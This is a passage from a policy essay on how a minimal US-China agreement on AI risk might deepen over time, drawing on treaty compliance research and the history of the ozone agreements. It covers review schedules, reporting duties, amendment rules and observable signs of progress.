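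### Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on easy compliance

States keep most of the treaties they sign, even those with weak enforcement. Some legal scholars and political scientists concluded that breaches usually come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or unexpected social change, and that governments should respond with advice and help. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called these writers the managerial school and questioned what their evidence showed.

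They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75% did any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

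Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each violation brings back full tariffs for two periods. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so punishments must get longer. Even the threat of permanent full tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

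Downs and colleagues said that nothing was wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, but they doubted that states could go much deeper without better enforcement. The ozone case partly supports their doubt. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline, the other parties helped pay to close its factories, as the managerial school would advise, but they also restricted its exports.

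For AI, this means that a perfect record on incident reports would be weak evidence that either government would honour a ban. A government gives up almost nothing by reporting that an agent has strayed onto a foreign website, but a ban would require it to give up a system that its generals want. The trust built through incident reports may not be enough to support that promise.

A shallow agreement can also make a deeper one less urgent. The 1963 test ban removed the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public. Governments did not sign a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and that ban is still not in force.

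### Liu's minimum framework and McGuire's ceiling

Liu Chong proposes shared terms for AI risk that leave industrial policy and core technology alone, and wants a minimum framework that can outlast the competition between the two countries. Such a framework can survive a trade war, as the 1972 naval agreement survived the worst years of the Cold War. But competition over AI is also a main source of the danger, so a framework that never interferes with it could last for decades without making an uncontrollable system much less likely.

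One item on Liu's list, the point at which developers should slow or stop training, offers a way out of this difficulty. Officials from the two countries could begin by just defining that point. Once both governments had a written definition, each would find it harder to claim later that a system past that point was harmless.

The limit McGuire sees on what talks can achieve depends partly on China's belief that it can still catch up. It would change if China gave up that hope, if the gap closed, or if an accident frightened both governments. Governments that would accept no limits on CFCs in March 1985 agreed 30 months later to cut CFCs by half. McGuire thinks the talks can help each government understand the risks and can build some confidence, even if they produce no rules.

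Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University gave VOA an even more modest goal for the talks, which is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. This would not bind anyone, but it could help the countries agree on what is happening, as the ozone negotiators had to do before they could set a limit.

### Whether survival crowds out fairness and a good future

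A minimal agreement may also expand only on the subject it started with. Its staff, data and routines will all concern survival, so its next steps probably will too. After 20 years, the two governments might have excellent shutdown drills but still no rule about who profits from AI or who is subject to its decisions.

MacAskill's contrast between surviving and making good futures better shows why someone might mind getting stuck at a minimal agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that its future if it survives is worth 10% of the best possible one. The expected value is then 8%. Making survival certain raises it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future raises it to 16%, so a diplomat who worked only on survival would be pursuing the smaller gain.

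The figures could easily be different, and improving the quality of the future is much harder to negotiate because people disagree about what would make it better. People who are alive and in control can also still argue about fairness and other questions. This answers the complaint about priorities, but it is less convincing to people whom an unfair arrangement would exclude from the argument.

The ozone treaties made room for fairness because poorer countries had bargaining power. China and India could have produced CFCs for billions of people, and they held out until the 1990 London meeting set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Countries without advanced chips or AI companies have less to withhold, so they can't rely on getting similar terms later. They would do better to ask now for a place on the agenda of the first review, and for separate talks on sharing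 the benefits of AI, so that a dispute over money does not hold up a rule about shutdown.

### Four features that make deepening more likely

The ozone agreements had four features that an AI agreement could copy.

- *Scheduled review.* From 1990, the parties had to reassess their limits at least every four years, after panels of experts had reported on the science and the available substitutes. AI changes so quickly that a yearly review would be more sensible.
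- *Reporting duties.* Each party reported its production, imports and exports every year. A promise to cut CFCs to half of their 1986 level would have meant nothing if nobody knew the 1986 level. The equivalent for AI is the domestic incident reporting that Paul Triolo considers a precondition for any hotline.
- *A technical body.* Permanent expert panels could tell diplomats when a substitute was ready. Triolo told VOA that an AI channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing safety institutes. He also expected its survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.
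- *Amendment without unanimity.* The Montreal Protocol allowed a two-thirds majority, if it represented at least half of consumption, to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change bound everyone. The parties have always managed to decide by consensus, but a delegate who knows that the others could outvote him has a reason to compromise.

One success is weak evidence that these features help. The 1992 climate convention also has reviews, reports and expert bodies, but its parties never adopted a voting rule for important decisions. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992. The lack of a voting rule may have contributed to this rise, but fossil fuels are also far harder to replace than CFCs.

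Two parties cannot decide by majority vote, but they could come close by letting changes take effect by default. The joint panel could propose changes to the agreed definitions, and each would take effect after 90 days unless both governments rejected it, so neither could block a change alone. Governments would foresee this and might insist on a weaker agreement at the start. The rule would have the best chance if it first applied only to the incidents that each side must report, and the parties extended it to the list of dangerous abilities after a few years of experience.

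### Signs that an observer could check

Neither more signatures nor repeated declarations show that an agreement is deepening. The table lists signs that are harder to fake.

| What to look at | The agreement is growing | The agreement has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A government reports its own company's failure before journalists or victims find it | Reports repeat what newspapers have already printed |
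| Definitions | Technical staff have changed a reporting threshold without waiting for a summit | There is no threshold, or nobody has revisited it |
| Political crises | Staff keep meeting after new sanctions or a confrontation over Taiwan | Meetings stop whenever relations worsen |
| Effect on developers | A company delays or changes a system that it would otherwise have released | Everyone complies and nobody's plans change |
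| Domestic politics | Legislators cite the agreement when they propose stricter rules | Legislators cite it as a reason to drop them |

The effect on developers is the most informative of the five, since it measures what Downs and colleagues meant by depth. It is also the hardest to observe, because a company can say it delayed a system for other reasons. To use it, an observer would need to record now what the leading companies in both countries say they plan to build, and later compare that with what they built.

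The parties to the ozone agreements took 30 months to go from a promise to share data to a numerical limit. Thirty months after the September 2026 summit is March 2029. If the two governments have published a reporting threshold and revised it at least once by then, the first prediction will look better. If they are still announcing that talks will continue, the second is probably right.
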